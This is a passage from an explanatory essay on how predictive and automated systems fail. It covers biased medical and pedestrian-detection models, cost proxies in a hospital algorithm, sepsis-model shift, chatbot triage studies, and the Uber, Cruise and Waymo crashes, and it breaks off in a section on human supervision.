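Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues found such a difference in 2021 with software they trained on three large US collections of chest X-rays. The software labelled ill patients healthy more often if they were women, Black, Hispanic, young or insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. The groups with more misses tended to have fewer false alarms. Noisier scores would usually raise both kinds of error, so the software seems to have been biased towards labelling these patients healthy. Lower base rates of disease in some of the groups could also have produced this pattern.

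Newer software still has this problem. In 2025, Yang, Liu and colleagues reported on a model trained on X-rays and radiologists' written reports. They tested it on five X-ray collections from several countries and compared it with experienced radiologists. The model disproportionately missed disease in disadvantaged groups, especially in patients who belonged to two of them, such as Black women. A hospital that knew only the model's average accuracy would not see this disparity.

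In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight pedestrian detectors on thousands of street images and found that they missed children considerably more often than adults. Detection also differed between men and women at night. A car could still avoid someone its detector missed in a single image, because its software examines many images a second and may also use radar.

Children's smaller size is one likely reason, and it can matter even if the car eventually detects the child. To a camera, a 1.1-metre child 18 metres away looks the same height as a 1.8-metre adult 30 metres away. Suppose the software brakes only once a person's image reaches that height. At 50 km/h, full braking takes 12 metres, so the car stops in time for both. At 65 km/h, it takes about 20 metres, so the car stops before reaching the adult but hits the child.

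Clothing can put people at risk too. Reflective strips like those on road workers' clothes make a person easier for human drivers to see, but in IIHS tests published in 2025, two of three cars usually failed to avoid a pedestrian dummy wearing them while crossing in the dark.

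## Wrong targets and unfamiliar conditions

Comparing error rates between groups helps only if the errors are measured against the right outcome. Software can get a good test score by accurately predicting the wrong outcome for everybody, or by predicting the right outcome well where its makers tested it, even if it does badly elsewhere.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so software selects the patients who seem to need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool, using its inputs, scores and patients' later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic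 hospital.

The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling their other patients in the top 45%.

The software's scores predicted cost almost equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, anaemia, kidney failure and high blood pressure than White patients with the same score.

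The scores were misleading because the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but some people cannot easily travel to a clinic or take time off work. Distrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudices may also have reduced spending. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency visits and dialysis. A simple comparison of average costs would not have revealed the lower spending, because Black patients were sicker overall and so cost more, at $8,442 a year against $7,540.

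To find out how much the choice of target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kind of data and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
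| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. The model was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that mainly wants to save money. However, evidence suggests that these programmes prevent medical crises without lowering overall costs.

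A larger figure from the same study, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The increase measures how unequal the original selection was, using illnesses that no model could have known about in advance.

Doctors had the final say on enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if they had chosen at random among patients with the same scores.

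The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to test a target that combined health with cost. By one measure, this cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with white patients who had the same scores, by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. The manufacturer and the researchers planned to build a better version for hospitals, but the trial did not change anyone's care.

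In October 2019, two New York State agencies told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sells the software, to show that the software did not discriminate or stop using it. A 2024 federal rule required health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from such tools. It is unclear from these steps how many hospitals now select patients differently.

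### When does a proxy matter?

Lenders also want to predict something they can't readily measure, which is whether someone will repay a mortgage over 30 years. Nobody can wait 30 years to train a model, so a common substitute is whether the borrower falls 90 days behind within two years. This measure counts a borrower as a failure for missing three payments during an illness, even if they later catch up and repay everything. It also counts borrowers as successes if they keep up for two years by emptying a pension and then default in the third.

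In a hypothetical example, a lender offers two kinds of loan. On ordinary loans, 4% of borrowers default within two years and 6% default over the life of the loan. On loans whose payments start low and jump after three years, the figures are 2% and 15%. A model that perfectly predicted two-year default would rate the second kind half as risky as the first, although its borrowers are two and a half times as likely to default over the life of the loan.

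Every measurable target is a proxy. Even a count of chronic conditions leaves out undiagnosed illnesses, which may be more common among people who get less care. Being a proxy is not enough reason to reject a target, because that standard would rule out every prediction model.

Some gaps between target and goal do no harm. If cost understated every patient's need by 20%, the hospital would still rank patients in the same order and pick the same people. The gap changes decisions when it is wider for some kinds of patient than for others. To check for this, reviewers can compare cases with the same score, especially near the cut-off, on a second measure of the real goal. If one identifiable kind of case is consistently worse off, the next step is to change the target and count how many decisions change.

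The health software fails this test badly, since patients with the same score had different blood test results, and changing the target changed which patients ranked highest. A lender could run the test by following borrowers with equal two-year scores for ten years. If every kind of loan defaulted equally often over that period, the two-year target would be good enough, and it gives an answer eight years sooner.

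A high correlation between two targets is not enough to pass the test. The predictions of Obermeyer and colleagues' three models were highly correlated, but the models selected noticeably different people. The test also needs a second measure that doesn't share the first one's distortion, and sometimes no such measure exists, as with overdiagnosed cancers.

### How conditions change

Even with the right target, software can fail when the cases it handles differ from those it was trained on. This difference, called distribution shift, takes several forms that need different fixes.

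Sometimes only the inputs change. A lender that trained its model on salaried employees may start receiving applications from freelancers with irregular incomes. The same facts about an applicant may predict default as they did before, but the training data included few comparable people, so the model has to extrapolate.

Sometimes the base rate changes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied four US health systems where between 2.2% and 7.1% of hospital visits involved sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill. A difference that large changes the share of alarms that are correct, and it also makes predicted probabilities wrong. If sick patients look the same in two places, and so do healthy ones, a score can be corrected with

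new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

A score of 10% that was accurate where sepsis was rarest should be about 27% where it was most common.

The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change. In 2020, US law let many borrowers pause their mortgage payments during the pandemic, and lenders generally had to keep reporting these loans as up to date. A record without late payments therefore became a weaker sign that someone could pay. Because the same record now meant something different, rescaling predictions by the base rate could not fix the problem, and lenders needed data on new outcomes.

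### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, released a sepsis predictor in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In the best-known outside test, published in 2021, a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong examined 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, about 7% of them with sepsis. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold the hospital used, the software missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It still raised alarms for 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

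Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of the first version in which the area under the curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83.

One problem was that the model's inputs included whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, and a doctor who orders them often already suspects an infection. Some of the model's apparent predictive ability may therefore have come from the suspicions of the doctors it was supposed to warn.

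Epic released a second version in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version learns from each hospital's own records and predicts sepsis as defined by an international medical consensus. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic, but more than 100 health care organisations still had the original.

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. It also performed better than the old version when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The new version is clearly better, but the study cannot separate the effect of local training from that of the other changes.

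False alarms are still common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. Staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours, unless the hospital silenced repeat alerts.

The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, when the model cannot give a reliable score. They made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Counting them as misses lowers the share caught there from 60% to about 42%.

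### X-ray software that recognised the hospital

Some models fail in new places because they have learned a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no medical connection to it. In a classic example published in 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained software to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images.

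A model could therefore score well by identifying which of the two hospitals an image came from, without using any information about the lungs. Labelling every Mount Sinai image suspicious and every NIH image safe gave an area under the curve of 0.86. A separate model identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images, helped by details such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient.

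The pneumonia model scored 0.93 on new images from the same two hospitals but only 0.82 on images from Indiana. Other factors, such as differences between patients, may have caused some of that drop. But the high score at the first two hospitals was poor evidence that the model had learned to recognise pneumonia.

Calculating the score separately for each hospital stops a model from benefiting from recognising the hospital, because each score then covers images from only one place. Other shortcuts can still raise the score. Patients too ill to walk to the X-ray room are often X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, so even within one hospital a model can use signs of that machine to predict severe illness.

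### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. It relies on cameras. Sun glare, fog and dust can obscure their view, so Tesla added software to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether that software works.

NHTSA opened its investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system on October 17, 2024, after four reported crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records the upgrade to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026. By then the agency had counted nine crashes, including the fatal one. It was looking into six more, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. The investigation now covers about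 3.2 million vehicles.

In the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD did not detect that the cameras were impaired, or gave no warning until just before impact. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's finding that in further crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla updated the warning software after the fatal crash, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

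A last-moment warning is almost useless. To stop from 100 km/h, a driver must brake fully from about 1.7 seconds before the car would hit the obstacle. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react therefore needs at least 3.2 seconds' notice, and more if they first have to work out what is wrong.

Jalopnik argues that Tesla should not have given up radar, which fog and glare barely affect. Elon Musk argued in 2021 that the cameras had become so good that radar only added noise. That may be true on a clear day, but his argument is weakest when fog or glare blocks the cameras' view. Nobody has shown that radar would have prevented these nine crashes, however. We also can't calculate a crash rate from them, because the number of miles FSD has driven in poor visibility is unknown. The true count may be higher, since gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

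On July 2, 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It has since announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

### Chatbots that judge medical urgency

Software that does well on exam questions may do worse with real patients, who leave things out and describe symptoms vaguely. This matters for the large language models that many people now consult about whether to see a doctor. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care, and under-triage means recommending less urgent care than they need.

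In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a health chatbot that OpenAI had launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases, made 16 versions of each and had the chatbot choose one of four levels of care, from staying at home to going to an emergency department at once. In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. It also recommended too much care in 65% of its answers about patients who could have stayed at home.

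The 52% comes from 64 answers about only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), so it does not mean that the chatbot misses half of all emergencies. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test on strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 answers.

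The way the researchers asked for answers may also have affected the results. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same emergency cases to six other models. The models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original instructions, and 50% of the time when the cases read like a patient's message and the models could answer freely. The rate fell to 21% when the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter.

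Every free-text answer that counted as an error fell into the "24 to 48 hours" category. Typically the model had told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to an emergency department if, for example, a home blood test result was high. A physician who reviewed some of these answers considered them safe, and disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department. Some of the reported errors are therefore disagreements about the right answer.

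That does not explain all of the errors. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in five of its 32 answers about ketoacidosis, whereas the six other models got all 24 right under the original instructions. The comparison is rough because Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran only one version of each case and did not test ChatGPT Health itself, but these five look like real mistakes.

None of these tests involved patients. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in Britain to work through described illnesses, some with a chatbot and others with whatever they would normally use. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, less often than people without them. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out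 important details. People also failed to pick out the chatbot's correct suggestions.

That experiment used old models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Newer models do better on written questions, but some do better than others. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of 50 high-risk breathing problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven. It would take another experiment like that of Bean and colleagues to find out whether people get equally good advice when they describe their own symptoms.

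### Testing locally, watching for change and declining to answer

The sepsis results are a strong reason for hospitals and lenders to test software on their own cases before they rely on it, but a local test needs a lot of data. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 370 patients with sepsis. If 2.2% of visits involve sepsis, that means about 17,000 visits, and as many again for each group of patients it wants to check separately. Lenders also have no outcome data for the people they reject.

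Local testing also fails to detect a wrong target if the test uses the same target. A hospital that checked the health-cost software against its own patients' costs would have found it accurate for both Black and White patients.

A system that passes a test once still needs monitoring because conditions keep changing. A lender can notice within days that its applicants have become younger or that its software is rejecting more of them. But it can't tell from the applications alone whether the same credit record now carries a different risk. If the software predicts default within two years, the lender has to wait two years after making the loans to find out fully.

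The software's own effects can distort measurements of its accuracy. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients flagged for sepsis would develop it, and early treatment prevents 20 of those cases. Only 20% of alarms will then appear correct in the records, and a model retrained on those records would underestimate the risk to such patients. Alarms can also look more accurate than they are, because they may prompt doctors to order blood cultures and antibiotics, which count towards the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small there, but they note that the problem has no standard solution.

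Software can also leave a case to a person when its prediction is uncertain or the case looks unfamiliar. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested models that assign a probability to each level of urgency. When 5% error was allowed, the best model could classify about half of users as having an emergency or not. The other half would need further questions or a human, so this approach saves less work than a model's overall accuracy might suggest. If unfamiliar cases come mostly from one group, such as borrowers with thin credit files, that group also waits longer.

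Abstaining works only if the software can detect when it is likely to be wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their own confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency. A rule that passed low-confidence answers to a clinician would have missed all 23. Tesla's warning software had the same weakness in the crashes under investigation, because it had to rely on impaired images to detect the impairment. Even when a system detects a problem in time, someone must be available to take over, which is easier to arrange in a hospital than in a car with three seconds to respond.

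## Automated driving: errors of seeing, predicting and choosing

An automatic brake handles one kind of emergency while a person drives. An automated driving system also has to follow the lane, give way, turn and decide how fast to pass a row of stopped cars. Engineers usually divide this work into four stages, which the software repeats many times a second. Each stage relies on the one before, so a car can carry out a sound plan based on wrong information about the road.

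| Stage | What the software has to work out | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is around the car, and where | Cruise, 2023: lost track of a woman under the car |
| Prediction | Where each object will go next | Uber, 2018: did not expect a woman to keep crossing the road |
| Planning | Which path and speed to choose | Waymo, 2026: perhaps drove too fast past a queue near a school |
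| Action | When and how hard to brake or steer | Uber, 2018: held back the brakes for a second |

Some newer systems train a single neural network to do several of these jobs at once, which makes it harder to locate a fault.

### Tempe: a pedestrian without a past

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a modified Volvo travelling at about 44 mph. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away.

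| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
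| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its type. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

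The wrong labels did so much damage because the predictions depended on them. A few successive positions would have shown something moving sideways towards the car's lane, whatever its label.

With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. It then began a one-second delay in emergency braking, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the human operator could take over. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. When the delay ended, the software still did not brake hard, and the car hit her at 39 mph. Its designers had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and allowed emergency braking only if it could prevent the collision entirely.

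At the start of the delay, the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at 43 mph. Braking at Uber's limit from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. The police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, and braking that hard would have stopped or nearly stopped the car before it reached her.

A delay can be reasonable if most alarms are false and another safeguard catches the real ones. Uber relied on the operator, who was looking down at a phone, and the car gave no warning until 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency brake whenever Uber's own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not prioritise between two sets of commands.

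Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own automatic braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfectly working sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked. Volvo's system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. Uber's software then delayed braking for a second, which Volvo's system would not have done.

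After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and to brake hard even if braking can only make a collision less severe. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, an estimate the company made after its engineers had studied the crash.

### San Francisco: the wrong kind of collision

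On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car until the impact (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024).

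The taxi stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull over. Fortune (2024) reports that the woman was pinned between the wheels and that the taxi dragged her 20 feet, causing severe injuries.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors of perception that Exponent found. The software had the wrong location for the woman, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and did not register that the taxi was already in the lane beside the kerb. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera from the impact to the final stop. The software detected them briefly but did not identify or track her.

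Pulling over makes sense after a minor side collision, because a car stopped in traffic is a hazard, but it is disastrous if someone is under the car. By the same threshold rule as for alarms, if stopping needlessly in the lane does one unit of harm and dragging a person does 1,000, the car should pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is below about 0.1%. Moments earlier, the software had tracked a pedestrian into the taxi's path and then lost her, so the chance was far above 0.1%, even without the view of her legs. Investigators concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on, according to IoT World Today.

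### Santa Monica: how fast to pass a school

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near her school in Santa Monica, California. The car was the last of five queuing at a stop sign. She ran into the road between it and the large SUV in front, and an empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way hit her. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), puts the taxi's speed at 17 mph before it braked. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The girl had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

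Waymo reported in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Both figures come from Waymo, and the NTSB's account gives no impact speed.

The comparison is plausible in terms of reaction time. If the car and the human both brake at 8 metres per second squared, a human who starts braking only about a quarter of a second later would hit her at 14 mph instead of 6. To check the claim, outsiders would need the video, the car's record of when it detected her and when it braked, and the reaction time Waymo's model used for the human.

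The company did not name the model, but it has published one called NIEON, which represents a driver who is not impaired and whose eyes are on the conflict. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that its reaction times come from data on real drivers. The model is a demanding standard in some ways, because no real driver always watches the road and because its result is the best outcome from braking, swerving left or swerving right. However, Waymo chooses how quickly the model reacts, and applying it to a particular crash can require expert judgement.

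NIEON also covers only the response to someone else's surprising action. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has long worked on self-driving car safety, objects to this limit. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that the right comparison is with a careful driver who slows down before any child appears. A child stepping out between cars is an ordinary event at school drop-off time, and he thinks Waymo, already under scrutiny for passing stopped school buses, should perhaps have avoided the area. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, similarly distinguishes a "careful" driver, who recognises risk early, from a "competent" one, who handles emergencies well, and Waymo's claim is only about competence.

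A small difference in speed would have mattered a great deal. Over a given braking distance, a car sheds a fixed amount of speed squared. The taxi went from 17 mph to 6, so it could have stopped completely from

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph

If the car had reacted the same way but been travelling at 15 mph, the speed limit on the stretch of road it had just left, it would have stopped before the point of impact. The human driver in Waymo's comparison, who reacts more slowly, would have stopped in time from 12 mph, assuming a reaction time of at least half a second.

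Anyone who knows that a child ran out will favour a lower speed, so whether 17 mph was an error depends on what the car's sensors could detect beforehand. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened the road-safety regulator's investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The regulator is examining whether the car used appropriate caution. However, the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports that the taxi was 8 mph under the limit and that police said the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the guard. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, wants Waymo to release the video, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). It could show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

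### Do cars need rules for whom to hit?

None of these crashes required the software to choose between victims. Yet much of the debate about the ethics of automated cars has concerned that choice. It borrows from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Applied to cars, the argument runs:

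1. Sometimes a car will be unable to avoid hitting someone but able to determine whom it hits.
2. Its software will be able to predict who would be hurt, and how badly, in each case.
3. The car's makers settle in advance how the software responds.
4. So they need rules for whom to hit.

Critics reply that forced choices hardly ever occur. A car with enough time and grip to steer towards one person rather than another can usually brake instead, which helps whoever is in front of it. But Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so a choice that arose only once in a billion miles would arise 3,000 times a year.

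The assumption that software can predict the outcomes is weaker. In Tempe, a car's software kept changing its classification of a woman between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. In San Francisco, another car's software lost track of a person the car had just hit. Software this unreliable cannot apply a rule that depends on a pedestrian's age. It could more realistically distinguish a person from a hedge, but choosing to hit the hedge doesn't require a philosophical theory.

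A car's behaviour in a crash comes from general instructions and training that its makers designed mostly for ordinary traffic, not from a programmer's list of preferred victims. Even a car that always brakes in its own lane is following a policy, and its makers are responsible for that policy. They need to decide how the car behaves when it cannot avoid a crash, but this doesn't require them to rank people.

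*The Moral Machine experiment*, which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published in 2018, is the best-known attempt to find out which lives the public thinks an automated car should save first. Visitors to a website decided whether a car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve, with each choice killing different characters. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

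The participants were volunteers, many of them young, educated men, so the results do not represent whole populations. The format also affected the answers, because someone who must choose between a child and a pensioner will reveal a preference even if they think a car should never act on it. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2020 that when people could choose to have the car treat everyone equally, most did so. Even a perfect survey of what people want would not prove what is right. Julian De Freitas and colleagues have argued for testing cars on practical common sense instead of dilemmas.

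### Risk in ordinary driving

A car's routine manoeuvres can affect who gets hurt, even when it faces no dilemma. Leaving a cyclist more room when overtaking moves the car closer to oncoming traffic. Driving faster past a school saves the passengers a few seconds but puts children at greater risk. Three of the Moral Machine researchers, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, made a similar point in 2019 using the example of bull bars. These metal bars on the front of some large vehicles protect the people inside but make a collision more dangerous for pedestrians.

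This version of the argument avoids the main objections to the trolley version. Choices about speed and space arise on every trip, and they require only estimates of risk, not knowledge of who will die. They also create a conflict of interest. Passengers have reason to prefer a car that protects them first, so a manufacturer has reason to sell one, while the cyclist has no say.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed a way to write such choices into a car's planning software. The software generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one poses to each road user:

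risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens

Harm runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the chance of a serious injury, which the researchers estimated from US crash records. Harm depends on the vehicles' speeds and masses, the angle and place of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. The researchers deliberately left out age and gender.

The software then gives each path a penalty score. The score includes a weighted sum of the average risk across road users, the average difference in risk between them, and a term for the worst possible harm to anyone. The software gives less weight to the risk to people who created the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules, but never ignores it entirely. Discomfort and lost time also raise the score, and the car takes the path with the lowest score.

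Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road with a concrete barrier on the other side. If the car passes close, the chance of hitting the cyclist is 0.08% and the harm would be 0.5, so the cyclist's risk is 0.0004. The passenger's risk is close to zero. If the car passes wide, the chance of hitting the cyclist falls to 0.04%, but there is a 0.3% chance of hitting the barrier, with a harm of 0.1 to the passenger. The car can also wait behind the cyclist. All these numbers are invented, and the risks are far higher than would be tolerable on a real road.

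| Per 100,000 | Pass close | Pass wide | Wait behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Passenger's risk | 0 | 30 | 2 |
| Average risk | 20 | 25 | 2 |
| Difference in risk | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Average + difference | 60 | 35 | 2 |

If only the average counts, passing close is better than passing wide. Passing wide increases the total risk, but it becomes the better choice when the weight on the difference reaches a sixth of the weight on the average. Waiting is safest but takes longer. If the average and the difference have equal weight, the car will overtake if the delay counts for more than 33 points.

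Geisslinger and colleagues add a maximum acceptable risk to keep saving time from outweighing safety. A car may take a path that exceeds this limit only when every available path does. A limit of 25 in 100,000 rules out both ways of overtaking, so the car has to wait, however long that takes.

The table leaves out the worst-harm term, which is the hardest to justify. This term ignores probability, so both ways of overtaking get the same penalty for a possible harm of 0.5, although one is twice as likely to injure the cyclist. On the table's scale, 0.5 is 50,000 points, enough to outweigh all the other terms. The researchers therefore shrink the harm by raising it to a power that someone has to choose.

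They tested the method in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, giving the principles equal weight. Compared with software that minimised only the car's own risk, the method greatly reduced the highest risks to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, while the car's own risk stayed similar. The simulated crashes gave less support, because pedestrians and cyclists suffered about the same harm under both, but there were few crashes to compare. The other road users in the simulation did not react to the car, so they could not test the rule about responsibility.

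In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue that this method still estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A car in another driver's blind spot may have precise information about that driver even though the driver can't see it. They therefore also estimated how uncertain each road user would be about the car's next move. In 683 simulated scenes, a car that balanced its own risk with everyone else's faced 7.5 to 8.7% more risk than one that considered only its own, while the risk to each of the other road users was 8.4 to 22.3% lower. A car that considered only other people's risk did worst overall.

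Some improvement was to be expected, since the balanced software was designed to reduce the same risk scores that the researchers then measured. They also set the other road users' uncertainty by hand. But the result suggests that a car can make other people noticeably safer with a modest increase in risk to its passengers. Deciding how much extra risk passengers should accept means weighing one group's losses against another's, as a lender does when it sets a cut-off for loans.

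Well-chosen weights cannot make up for failures of perception and prediction. In Tempe, the software did not predict a conflict with the woman's path until 1.5 seconds before the impact. Her estimated risk would have been close to zero until then, so a larger weight would have changed little. In Santa Monica, the girl was hidden behind an SUV, and the formula of Geisslinger and colleagues counts only road users whom the car has detected. To slow down in time, a car would have to use clues such as the time of day, the school and the queue of cars to estimate the risk to a child its sensors had not yet detected.

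## Human supervision and its own errors

When software misreads a scan or a road, a person can in principle step in. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) cites a World Health Organization principle that final medical decisions should remain with humans, and notes that the EU's AI Act requires continuing human oversight of diagnostic AI. The case for such a check rests on four premises:

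1. The person can recognise the machine's errors.
2. The person has the time and attention to act.
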